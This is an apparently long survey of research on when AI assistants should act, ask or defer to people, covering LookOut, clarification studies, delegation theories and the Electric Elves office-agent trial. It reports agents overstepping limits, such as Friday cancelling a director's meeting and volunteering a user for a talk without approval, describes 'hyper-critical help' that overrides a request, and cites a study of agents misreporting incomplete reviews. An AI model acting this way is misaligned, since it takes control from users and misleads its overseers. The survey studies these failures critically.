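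Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* says that the uninvited tips came from a separate, fairly simple set of rules, which the Office team added to bring the character forward. His group had worried, it says, that the tips would distract people. Horvitz had an obvious interest in separating his research from an unpopular product, but the 1998 paper had already set out what was missing from the product, and Salon (1997) had reported him playing down the Assistant's abilities in the year of its release.

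Most users never encountered the calculation, so we can learn little from this history about whether it works. Microsoft put more than 25,000 hours of usability studies into Office 97, so the Assistant's problems can't have come from a simple lack of testing. SIGCIS quotes a Microsoft engineer's explanation that the Assistant was optimised for first-time use. A suggestion that is welcome at first can be maddening by the tenth time, and a short laboratory session would mostly capture the first reaction.

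### Clarifying questions from language models

LookOut handled one kind of request, and extending it to another would have required a new classifier and new utilities. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) calls the need for such numbers a "major cold start hurdle" and avoids it by using a language model. Its assistant, GUMBO, takes screenshots as someone works and builds a list of guesses about that person, each with a confidence score. It might infer that the user is going to a wedding, owns no formal clothes and is short of money, and suggest looking for a cheap suit to rent.

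GUMBO then applies Horvitz's rule. The language model estimates the probability that the suggestion will be useful, the benefit if it is, and the harm of showing a useless suggestion or withholding a useful one. Its developers found that too many suggestions still got through. GUMBO applies the rule to each suggestion separately, which doesn't account for a fifth interruption in a minute being worse than the first, so they added a limit of one suggestion a minute. LookOut's rule doesn't account for earlier interruptions either, but this probably mattered less because people open emails one at a time.

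Ordinary chatbots have the opposite problem, because they rarely ask anything. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), which Horvitz co-wrote, examined logs from two collections of conversations with chatbots and a third in which a person played the assistant. The researchers used a language model to label each turn and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots sought or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. In 45% of their turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

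The human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so the chatbots' 2% is not as bad as it looks. The two differed more in how often users afterwards corrected a misunderstanding, which they did in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with human assistants. Some of that gap may reflect harder requests, because the tasks differed between the collections. Still, it suggests that asking at the wrong times was as much a problem for the chatbots as asking too rarely.

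LookOut takes the value of asking a question as given. Two experiments from 2026 tried to improve the choice by calculating this value from what the assistant would do after each possible answer. They used an older idea from decision theory, the value of information, which is the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer minus the expected utility of the best action now. The assistant should ask if this difference is greater than the utility lost by asking.

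In the earlier table, the best choice without asking at p = 0.5 is to do nothing, which is worth 0.6. If asking carried no penalty, the system would act after a "yes" and do nothing after a "no", for an average of 0.95, so the user's answer is worth 0.35. The table implies that the penalty for asking is 0.15 if the user wants the service and 0.2 if not, or 0.175 on average. This is less than 0.35, so the question is worth asking.

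In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues tested the approach with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task mixed a guessing game about 100 animals, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with diagnosing 15 diseases, where it earned 10. Others involved choosing a flight for someone with unknown preferences and shopping from an instruction with details removed. The program assigned a probability to each possible intention, simulated the answers to several questions, and asked the best one if its benefit outweighed the burden of asking. The methods used for comparison included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

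The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and cost. It did less well at higher question costs. On the guessing and diagnosis task with Gemini, the method scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a cost of 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0.

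An assistant with accurate probabilities should not, on average, lose points by following this rule, so the model probably overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis than for animals, and diagnosis carried most of the points. Like LookOut, the program needs good estimates of p as well as a sound rule for using them.

A program called REVOIR also takes into account that the user may correct the assistant afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested it on ambiguous questions and on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. REVOIR builds on assistance games, a framework in which an agent can gain from deferring to a person because it does not know what that person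 wants.

In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model that Patel and colleagues had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. Better timing alone can't easily explain that result, since the other assistant got plenty of answers, so REVOIR probably also made better use of what it learned. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched the assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

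When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. This fits Horvitz's advice to limit the harm from poor guesses. In the illustrative table, if an easy undo raised the utility of unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the system would start acting without asking when the probability that the user wants the action reached 0.57 instead of 0.82.

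Giving a model more time to reason did not produce the same judgement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" setting it asked very few questions. They suggest it spent the extra effort composing a better answer without checking whether it had understood the request. They saw similar trends in other small models but did not test the largest ones.

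A language model also played the users in these tests. Human annotators agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for judging answers but is much weaker evidence that it can judge how annoying a question is. REVOIR's penalty for a question about an ambiguous request depends on the number of words, while Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, whether it is the first or the tenth. Both papers leave trials with real users to future work, so the designer still chooses the penalty for an interruption, as in LookOut.

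## Two theories of delegation: Castelfranchi and Falcone, and Barber

Horvitz's calculation depends on somebody having already decided what the assistant may do. LookOut could draft an appointment, but it wasn't responsible for getting its user to a meeting on time, which might require moving other appointments, booking a taxi or warning the organiser that she would be late. People who delegate a task like that also delegate many smaller decisions, mostly without listing them. At the 1999 symposium, two research groups presented theories of what delegation transfers.

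In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi of Italy's National Research Council examined how freely an agent working for a client may interpret the client's request. Suzanne Barber's group at the University of Texas at Austin studied how a team of software agents divides up the decisions about a goal.

### What a request leaves open

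Falcone and Castelfranchi treat a task as an action paired with the result it should bring about. If a traveller tells a booking agent to buy a seat on the 9 a.m. flight to Rome next Tuesday, she has specified the action completely, which is closed delegation. If she says "get me to Rome for Tuesday's two o'clock meeting", she has specified only the result. This is open delegation, and the agent also has to find the possible routes and choose one. She can leave the timing open too, by saying "book when the fare looks right", which lets the agent judge when the fare is right.

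People use open delegation to save effort, and often because they lack the information to be specific. The traveller, for example, may not know which flights still have seats. Falcone and Castelfranchi think some openness is unavoidable, since any agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. If the traveller also gives the agent only part of a larger plan, there may be nobody who knows the whole plan, since she doesn't know the route and the agent doesn't know what the meeting is for.

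Delegation in their sense doesn't require an agreement. In "weak" delegation, one party plans around something it expects another to do anyway. The traveller might count on sharing a taxi with a colleague who always takes one from the airport. In "strict" delegation, the other party knows it is being relied on, accepts the task and makes a commitment to the first party to do it. The difference matters when plans change, because a colleague who doesn't know the traveller is relying on him has no reason to warn her that he is taking the train.

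### Doing more than the client asked, or something else

Adoption is the agent's side of the arrangement, and it can involve different levels of help. The table illustrates each level with the closed request for a seat on the 9 a.m. flight.

| Level of help | What the agent does | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Does exactly what the client asked | Books the 9 a.m. flight |
| Overhelp | Does what she asked and more, within her plan | Books the flight and a taxi to the meeting |
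| Critical help | Gets the result she wanted by a different action | Books the 8 a.m. flight because the 9 a.m. one is often late |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the action and also does more | Books the 8 a.m. flight and a taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest she overlooked, giving up at least part of the result she asked for | Books nothing, because a strike would make her miss a hospital appointment on Wednesday, and arranges a video call |

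An agent can also do less than the client asked if it lacks the skill, the information or the right conditions. It might reserve the seat but leave the payment to her because it cannot confirm the name on her passport.

Falcone and Castelfranchi expected clients to accept most of this extra help, since the agent acts for them and, in their analysis, has no goals of its own. But they saw several ways it could cause conflict. The agent may upset arrangements it doesn't know about, such as a colleague's plan to meet the 9 a.m. flight. The client may know that the agent's alternative won't work, perhaps because the earlier flight lands too far from the meeting. Or the agent may lack the authority to change the plan, even for the better. A company could settle some of these questions of authority beforehand with policy rules, and other researchers designed formal languages for writing such rules.

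To give anything beyond literal help, the agent must know why the client made the request, and even the human experts in the Lumière study were usually unsure of that. If the booking agent wrongly concludes that a video call would be enough, the traveller misses a meeting she would have reached with literal help. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that the better an agent is at solving problems for itself, the more likely it is to produce something its client did not expect. But their levels classify what an agent does and don't include a way to calculate which level it should choose. Horvitz's method could partly provide this by comparing the expected utility of booking the 8 a.m. flight, asking the traveller about it, and booking the 9 a.m. flight as instructed.

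### Trust, checking and who makes the adjustment

Trust determines how much a client delegates, and it varies between parts of a task. The traveller may trust the agent to find every available flight but not to weigh the price against an early start. In that case she can delegate the search and choose the flight herself.

She also has to decide who will check that the booking went through. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this checking "control", a narrower meaning than in "transfer of control". She can check it herself, leave it to the agent, ask a third party such as her office, or let it go unchecked. In their theory, an agent is more autonomous from its client when the task is less specified, when the agent makes more of the decisions, and when the client gives up the checking or leaves it to the agent.

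Their 1999 paper left open how these arrangements change over time. They took this up in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (2001), under the name adjustable social autonomy. Either side can expand or reduce the agent's autonomy. The traveller might insist on approving each booking after an expensive mistake, and stop insisting after several good trips. The agent can take on more than she gave it if it has more confidence than she does in its abilities or in the circumstances, and less if it has less confidence. For example, an agent with permission to choose any flight might hand the choice back when a strike makes every option risky. The agent's autonomy also depends partly on who may reopen the negotiation. Falcone and Castelfranchi offered only preliminary hints about the protocols the two sides would use.

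Researchers later applied the theory to robots. *Towards trustworthiness and transparency in social human-robot interaction* describes an architecture that lets a robot choose among the levels of help each time a person gives it a task. In *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) proposed a simulated experiment in which a robot learns how far to trust its own model of the user. They designed it to show that the robot could keep the user satisfied even as that model got worse. A simulation can test whether the mechanism works as intended, but it is weak evidence of how a traveller would react to finding that her agent had decided not to book the flight.

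### Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy: dividing up the decision

Barber's group called its approach Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy. Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, define an agent's autonomy over a goal as the degree to which other agents do not intervene in deciding how to pursue it. They describe each arrangement with three sets:

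- D, the agents that make the decisions
- G, the goals those decisions are about
- C, the agents that must carry the decisions out

Suppose three colleagues are going to the Rome meeting, and each has an assistant program with the goal of getting its owner there. If the assistants decide together, all three belong to both D and C, and G contains all three goals. If two vote for the 8 a.m. flight and one for the 9 a.m. flight, all three book the 8 a.m. flight, because the outvoted assistant is still in C. Martin and Barber call this arrangement "true consensus", although it requires only equal shares in the decision, not agreement.

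In a second arrangement, one assistant is the "master". It is the only member of D and chooses the flight for everyone. The other two are "command-driven" and have no say. The assistants could also be "locally autonomous", each choosing its own owner's flight. An agent can have different roles for different goals, so the assistant that chooses the flight might be command-driven for the hotel.

With equal votes, each assistant in the consensus group has a third of the decision. The full version of the representation also allows unequal votes, and then the shares can be misleading. If one assistant has three votes and the others have one each, their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, but under majority voting the assistant with three votes always wins and the other two cannot affect the decision.

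Agents can change the arrangement while they run. One agent proposes new roles, the others accept the proposal, reject it or make a counter-proposal, and a final message confirms the result. An agent may leave an arrangement at any time by informing the others, but it is penalized for breaking its commitment. In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (2002), Barber and Martin insist that a group must explicitly agree on how much autonomy each member has.

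### Three radars and 72 situations

Martin and Barber tested the idea in a simulation of four ships with radars, which interfere with each other when they are close together and use similar frequencies. Three of the ships each had an agent that set the radar's frequency and tried to keep the total interference low. The fourth ship, in the middle, had a weaker radar that no agent controlled.

The researchers varied whether the agents could communicate, whether they could sense the other ships' positions, whether interference went both ways or only northwards, and how far apart the ships were. This gave 72 situations. In each one they tried five arrangements: each agent acting alone, one master commanding the other two, all three voting, and two mixed arrangements in which a pair worked together and the third acted alone. They ran each combination 200 times from different starting frequencies.

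No arrangement was best in every situation. Acting alone gave the least interference in 44% of the situations and voting in 13%. A master commanding one agent while the third acted alone was also best in 13%, and a master commanding both in 4%. The rest had no clear winner. Communication made a large difference, as agents acting alone did well when it was down and voting did better when it was available. An agent acting alone could change frequency in one step, while a master's orders took two and a vote took three.

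A second experiment tested whether switching between arrangements was worth the disruption. Martin and Barber generated 20 random sequences of 27 situations and compared adaptive agents with agents that kept one arrangement throughout. They also included agents that switched at random, to see whether change alone would help. The adaptive agents had the least interference in all 20 sequences.

The agents that switched arrangements had a considerable advantage, though, because they could look up how well each arrangement had performed in each situation in the first experiment. Martin and Barber present this lookup as a way to test whether switching can improve performance, not as a method for real systems. They report that a simple set of rules gave similar results in other experiments. The situations also lasted much longer than the agents needed to reorganise. The experiments therefore support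 switching where the best arrangement varies noticeably between situations and the agents have time to change, but they don't show how an agent would cope with a situation unlike any it has seen.

Martin and Barber deliberately left people out of their experiments, to show that switching improved performance even without differences in ability or concerns about safety and trust. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009) complained that research on distributed decision-making typically ignored groups of people and machines. A person cannot vote every time a radar needs a new frequency, and might not accept being outvoted by two programs. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper reports no experiment, so neither theory came with evidence that people could use it to supervise an agent.

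### Autonomous from whom?

The theories differ on how autonomous an agent is when its owner lets it decide how to do a task but it must share those decisions with other agents. One example is the assistant that voted for the 9 a.m. flight and lost. Its owner had told it only to get her to Rome. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, it is highly autonomous from her, since she neither chose the flight nor limited its options. For Barber, its autonomy is limited because it had only one of the three votes.

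The two theories also differ if the owner lets her assistant choose flights by itself but checks every booking and cancels the ones she dislikes. The assistant is the only decision-maker, so it has full autonomy on Barber's measure. Falcone and Castelfranchi would rate it less autonomous than an assistant whose owner never checks its bookings. Martin and Barber mention vetoes and supervisors' approval only as possible extensions, although these are the usual ways people control agents in practice.

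For a person supervising an agent, the more useful definition of autonomy is independence from that person, because it includes checking and the right to intervene as well as the choice itself. Autonomy defined as a share in the decision is easier to calculate and adjust, which allowed Barber's group to run experiments. This definition also covers a problem that Falcone and Castelfranchi's two-party examples leave out. An owner gains little by giving her assistant complete freedom if the assistant then commits itself to obeying someone else's decisions.

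### Intelligent AI Delegation

Delegation became a practical problem again when developers began building language-model agents that hand work to one another. One reason to delegate is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), which draws on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, a model can work within this limit by giving subtasks to other agents and receiving only condensed results.

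*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a general framework for such systems and cites Castelfranchi and Falcone. Its distinction between "atomic execution" and "open-ended delegation" is close to theirs between closed and open tasks. In both theories, trust determines how much freedom an agent gets and how closely others monitor it. The paper starts, as Martin and Barber do, from contingency theory, the view from organisational research that no single structure works best everywhere. It also recommends that agents question a request that seems harmful or ambiguous in context. This is more cautious than critical help, in which the agent may simply carry out its own alternative.

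Much of what they add concerns long chains of delegation. Castelfranchi and Falcone had listed the possibility of sub-delegation as one dimension of their theory, but Tomašev and colleagues work out what each link would need. Suppose the traveller's assistant hires a travel agent program, which uses a payment program to buy the ticket. Each program should pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. The payment program might be able to spend €300 on one ticket but not read the traveller's email. The travel agent program checks the payment program's work and sends a signed report to the assistant, so the assistant relies on the travel agent program's ability to check.

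Another proposal is to delegate only work whose result somebody can verify, and to keep splitting a task until every part meets that condition. This works better for code with automatic tests than for booking travel, because a program can verify a hotel's price and its distance from the meeting and still book one the traveller dislikes. Tomašev and colleagues accept that subjective tasks usually need a person to define success and give feedback along the way.

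How the system responds to a failure depends on whether anyone can undo it. If the payment program fails to reserve a refundable ticket, the travel agent program can automatically try another supplier. If a failure is serious and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person. At certain points in a long chain of delegation, an agent would also have to accept full liability for everything done further down, or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. The framework provides for insurance and for deposits that an agent forfeits if it fails, but somebody would have to put up the money, since a program has nothing of its own to lose.

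Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who get too many approval requests will start granting them without much thought. They suggest letting routine steps run and demanding more attention from the person when the system is uncertain. They also revive Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills, which is to sometimes give people work that an agent could have done.

The framework remains untested. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments and offer their additions to existing agent protocols only as illustrations. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026), which formalises and extends their ideas, wrongly describes their paper as an empirical study.

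One related experiment suggests that reports passed up a chain will need independent checks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested six models on the same review tasks, with instructions either to use subagents or to work alone, in 1,200 runs across five scenarios. Delegation led the agents to read more material, but when a review was incomplete, the final report could still mislead the reader about that. A signature would show which agent had written such a report, but someone would still have to find out what the agent had left unread.

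## Electric Elves: office agents in daily use

From June to December 2000, about ten people at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) let software agents run part of their working day. The project, Electric Elves, provided a record of people living with agents that could act for them without asking, which the theories of delegation lacked. Each person had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give talks, ordered lunch and showed colleagues where its user was. According to ISI, DARPA's Control of Agent-based Systems programme funded the project.

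### What the agents did

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of about 15 agents. Nine were Fridays, and the rest did jobs such as tracking flights and finding people with the right skills for a task. A program can easily check a flight every few minutes, or track someone's position all morning in case they are going to be late, which most people would think unreasonable to ask of a secretary.

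Friday used the calendar, activity on the user's computer, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it to work out where its user was. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday sent a message to their phone or handheld computer to ask whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without them. Friday passed the answer on to the other people's agents. If the user didn't answer, Friday had to choose.

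USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes a case in which an agent successfully acted on its own. Milind Tambe, who led the research group, had driven to the airport to collect a visitor and got stuck in traffic. His Friday agent inferred from GPS data that he would be late and postponed his next meeting.

The agents also held auctions to find a speaker for the group's research meetings. Each user's Friday agent could bid on the user's behalf, stating whether the user was able to give the talk and whether they were willing. Bids might arrive over several days, but the speaker needed time to prepare, so an auctioneer agent had to decide when to stop waiting for better ones. The group's leader could also step in and choose the speaker.

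For lunch, the agents picked meals that other people had rated highly and faxed the order to a nearby restaurant. The owner of a local Subway said that "more and more computers are getting to order food" and that he might have to start marketing to them.

Much of the agents' information came from websites, and a small change in a site's layout could make a program pick up the wrong text. The team's software therefore learned the usual pattern of each kind of data, such as the number followed by a capitalised word that begins many street addresses. If new data no longer fitted the pattern, the software could try to repair itself. The agents had no such check on their guesses about what a user wanted, such as whether Tambe would rather have the meeting start without him when GPS showed he was on a motorway.

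### Two decision trees and a five-minute limit

The first version of Friday used decision trees to learn from its user's answers. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions. It might first check whether the user is in the building, then how many people are coming to the meeting, and so on until it reaches an answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) explain that they borrowed the method from CAP, an earlier program that advised people on scheduling meetings.

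Whenever a decision came up during training, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. C4.5, a standard learning algorithm, turned these examples into a decision tree for choosing actions. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions itself in future, and the algorithm built a separate permission tree from those answers. If the permission tree allowed Friday to act, Friday did what the action tree recommended. Otherwise it asked the user and waited.

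Early tests were promising, but Friday would wait indefinitely for its user to decide, while colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting for news. The learned permission tree predicted which decisions people wanted to make themselves, but not whether they would be available to make them.

The team then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday acted on its own. This helped with the waiting, but the time limit applied only to decisions that, according to the permission tree, users wanted to make themselves. When time ran out, Friday therefore used the action tree in exactly the cases where users had not wanted to rely on it.

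Five minutes was also far too short for most of these questions. Scerri and colleagues later estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their office computer, an hour to answer one on a handheld, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If, as in their later model, someone who has not yet answered is equally likely to do so at any moment, about 63% of people at their desks would answer within five minutes, but only 8% of those on a handheld and fewer than 0.2% of those deciding about a talk.

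### Four failures

The team reports several dramatic failures once this version was running around the clock. In one, Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. The action tree had drawn too broad a rule from a few examples, as learning programs often do. In CAP this would have produced bad advice, but Friday acted on the rule itself. It also treated cancelling like any other answer, without accounting for how much worse a wrong cancellation is than a needless delay.

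The Friday agent of David Pynadath, another member of the team, wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. It had asked him what to do and cancelled when he didn't reply within five minutes. Postponing the meeting would have done less harm and given him more time to reply.

Another Friday agent, correctly applying a learned rule, postponed a single meeting almost 50 times by five minutes each, about four hours in total. Each short delay may have looked reasonable by itself, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other people in the meeting. One long postponement would have been better. Like LookOut, Friday did not consider how often it had already disturbed people.

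Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. The action tree had over-generalised again, and this time the time limit made things worse, because Friday asked him but followed the wrong rule when he didn't answer in time. Friday had little reason to hurry, since nobody was waiting in a meeting room for the answer and an auction could stay open for days.

Scerri and colleagues thought C4.5 might in theory have learned to handle all these cases, but only with a very large amount of training data. Collecting that data in an office would have involved wrongly cancelling more meetings.

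### Seven months of use

The team replaced the decision trees with a planner that compared whole sequences of asking, waiting, postponing and deciding, and accounted for the time colleagues would lose. One plan was to ask the user five minutes before the meeting, keep waiting at the start time, and postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still missing five minutes after that. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The wider group began using the agents regularly only after the switch to the planner.

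The two main accounts of the project give different totals for that period.

| | Scerri and colleagues | Chalupsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings monitored | Nearly 700 | 1,128 |
| Meetings moved | About half, for most users | 285 (25%) |
| Moved by an agent without the user | Usually half or more | 230 of the 285 (81%) |
| Speaker auctions closed without a person | 5 of 7 | 6 of 8 |

The difference in the last row comes from the extra auction, which took place on 21 November. Neither account explains the gap in the number of meetings. Scerri and colleagues count a regular meeting as delayed if someone cancelled it, for example because of travel, which may explain part of the difference in how many meetings moved. The totals combine users who had fewer than 20 meetings with users who had more than 250. In both sets of figures, the agents made a large share of the changes by themselves,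 and people made many by hand.

The auction dates are also inconsistent. Scerri and colleagues date the auctions to 2001 in one table and 2000 in another. The year must be 2000, because the team places the auctions in the seven months of heavy use, and most users left or graduated soon afterwards. The table with the wrong year also lists two auctions for 3 August. Chalupsky and colleagues date one of them 31 August, which is more likely for a meeting that normally took place weekly.

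A person decided two of the auctions, both in unusual circumstances, such as a visitor coming to speak. On 27 July the agents automatically chose someone listed as willing to give the talk but not capable of it. Both accounts present this as a sign of flexibility, because the agents settled on a speaker without a perfect bid. It could equally be a reason to ask the group's leader.

The researchers also noticed that they sent few emails about running late, spent less time waiting in meeting rooms and no longer had to recruit speakers by email. These are impressions from daily use, and nobody counted the emails before and after. The figures for meetings show how often Friday acted, but they are weak evidence of how often it was right to do so, because an agent that delayed every meeting by 15 minutes would also record many autonomous delays.

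### Did the serious errors stop?

The agents never repeated any of the four mistakes, which Scerri and colleagues regard as the strongest evidence for the redesign. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

The almost 50 postponements are the least informative of the four cases because the new planner effectively prevented an agent from postponing the same meeting more than three times, whatever the quality of its other decisions. Wrong cancellations were still possible, but the planner penalized them heavily, which made Friday ask the user before cancelling. None occurred over seven months, which is some evidence that the penalty worked.

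The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances Friday had to go wrong. If nearly 700 meetings produced no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 230, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes that each meeting was an independent test and that somebody noticed every error. The team lists the first version's failures but not the number of meetings it handled, so its error rate can't be calculated for comparison. The team also had no comparison group working without the agents, or with the old version, over the same months.

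The users were not typical office workers either. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe all had Fridays, and USC Viterbi describes the group as using themselves "as guinea pigs" for a system they had invented and programmed. They knew what made an agent act and how to stop it, and they had reasons to be patient with it that an accountant or a receptionist would not share. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that users' feedback is too subjective to show whether the agents' decisions were the best possible, and claim only that the decisions were reasonable.

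The users' behaviour may also have hidden some errors. Some users began arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. If someone hurries to a meeting for this reason, it starts on time and no mistake by Friday is recorded. The redesign probably removed the worst behaviour, since the old faults had clear causes and the new planner addressed each of them. But we can't know from the trial how well Friday would have worked for people who made no effort to accommodate it.

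### Privacy and office manners

Seven years after the trial, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues reviewed its problems in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008), though they still called the deployment a success. They had designed the project to study how software agents coordinate with one another. They wrote that they had not anticipated the issues of adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms, and met them only once the agents were at work in a real office.

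Privacy was a problem because Friday needed so much information about its user. It tracked the user's location and posted it on a web page, which colleagues often used to find one another. Users felt they had less privacy, and they also worried about the security of details such as the credit card numbers that paid for lunch. Without the tracking, Friday would have lost much of the evidence it used to predict whether someone would be late, and would have had to ask more questions or make worse guesses.

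An agent can disturb an office's habits even when it works as intended, as the example of the people who came early shows. In many offices, colleagues quietly tolerate someone arriving two minutes late, but Friday could turn those two minutes into an official postponement and notify everybody. Its user might reasonably prefer to walk in late and apologise. An override would not fully repair this, because the others would already have received the notice before the user could restore the original time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that went wrong, files the 2008 article under the heading "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

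### The Travel Elves at DARPA

Tambe expected systems like his to reach the market soon. USC Viterbi reported in 2001 that DARPA was interested in using them to track individual soldiers and sailors in manoeuvres involving thousands of troops. The agency also liked the results enough to ask for a version for its own use.

The office version was hard to set up elsewhere. It needed detailed information about people's calendars, and installing it at DARPA raised problems with privacy and with access to the agency's internal services. The people who gave up their privacy at ISI were mostly the researchers who wanted the experiment to work, whereas DARPA's staff had no such stake in it.

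The researchers decided to deploy a different application, the Travel Elves, which monitored people's journeys. It seemed well suited to wider use because it could reach travellers through wireless devices such as mobile phones and run entirely outside DARPA, with no connection to the agency's internal systems. But the lack of a connection also limited what an agent could safely do. An agent that can't see a traveller's calendar can warn her that her flight will land late, but it can't work out which meetings to move.

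Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) write in *Beyond the elves* that even with this more limited service, "things did not go exactly as planned" at DARPA, and that the experience led them to new research on making such agents more intelligent.

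## Transfer-of-control strategies: how long to wait for a person

The planner that ended Friday's worst mistakes came from a general model of how long an agent should wait for someone who may not answer. Scerri and colleagues published the model in the same 2002 paper as their account of Friday's failures. They argued that earlier methods let an agent choose only once between deciding for itself and handing the decision to a person and waiting. An agent that handed over the decision had no plan if the person didn't answer. With a transfer-of-control strategy, the agent plans a sequence of steps in advance, which can pass control back and forth and gain extra time.

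### The notation

The researchers write a strategy as a string of letters. A means the agent makes the decision, and H means the agent gives a human control of the decision. D means the agent changes the team's arrangements to relieve the time pressure, usually by postponing something. The agent follows the letters from left to right and stops as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

| Strategy | What the agent does when its user may be late for a meeting |
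|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| H | Asks the user and waits, however long that takes |
| H(5)A | Asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| HA | Asks, waits for whatever time gives the best result on average, then decides |
| HDA | Asks, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, and decides if there is still none |

When Friday's decision trees indicated that it should ask, the earliest version used H and the next one used H(5)A. Strings can be longer and include several people or other agents. In ADAH, for example, the agent first tries to decide. If its computer is busy with more urgent work, the agent postpones the meeting, tries again and finally asks the user.

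The agent has to plan the whole sequence of steps because the value of asking a person depends on what the agent will do if nobody answers. Without such planning, the assistant agent Friday had postponed one meeting almost 50 times.

### What a strategy is worth

The model needs four quantities:

- Decision quality is the expected utility of the decision that a person or agent would make. It reflects both the chance of a mistake and the harm the mistake would do.
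- Response probability is the chance that a reply arrives at each moment after the agent asks.
- Wait cost, W(t), is the total loss to the team if the decision is still unmade at time t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline.
- A D action has a fixed price and moves the team back to an earlier point on the wait-cost curve. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next quarter of an hour costs only as much as the quarter of an hour before a meeting normally does.

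A decision made at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far. To get the expected utility of a strategy, the agent averages this value over all the times at which a decision might come. For HA, where the agent takes control back at time T, the formula is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A − W(T)]

Here Q_H and Q_A are the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the chance that no reply has come by time T. The integral covers cases when the person answers in time, and the last term covers cases when the agent takes over.

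Suppose the wait cost after t minutes is e^(0.1t), which is 1 at the start, about 2.7 after ten minutes and about 20 after half an hour. The person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The person replies at a constant rate, meaning that a reply is equally likely in the next minute however long the agent has waited. These numbers are illustrative, but the researchers also used an exponential wait cost and a constant reply rate in their calculations.

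At any moment, the agent can compare deciding now with waiting a little longer. The team has already lost the wait cost so far, whatever the agent does next. Further waiting brings some chance of a decision worth 4 more than the agent's own, while the wait cost continues to rise. The agent should therefore keep waiting as long as:

reply rate × gap in quality > slope of the wait cost

(Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the same condition.)

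If replies take five minutes on average, the rate is 0.2 a minute and the left side is 0.8. The slope of the wait cost, 0.1e^(0.1t), reaches 0.8 after about 21 minutes, so the agent should take back control at that point. There is a 98% chance that the person will have answered by then. This strategy has an expected utility of 8.1, compared with 5 if the agent decides at once and 7.1 if it stops waiting after five minutes, as Friday used to.

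If replies take an hour on average, the left side is 0.07, which is less than the slope's starting value of 0.1. The agent should therefore decide at once, even though the person would make a better decision.

Now suppose the agent is much worse at the decision, so that the gap is 40. The left side becomes 0.67, and the agent should wait about 19 minutes even for someone who takes an hour on average to answer. But the chance of an answer within 19 minutes is only 27%, so the agent will usually have to make the decision itself, and make it badly. It would do better to arrange more time for the person to answer.

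### Three lemmas

Scerri and colleagues proved three lemmas about which strings are worth considering. By the first, adding an A to the end of a strategy improves it if, at some point, the expected loss from leaving the decision with the person is greater than the advantage of the person's decision over the agent's.

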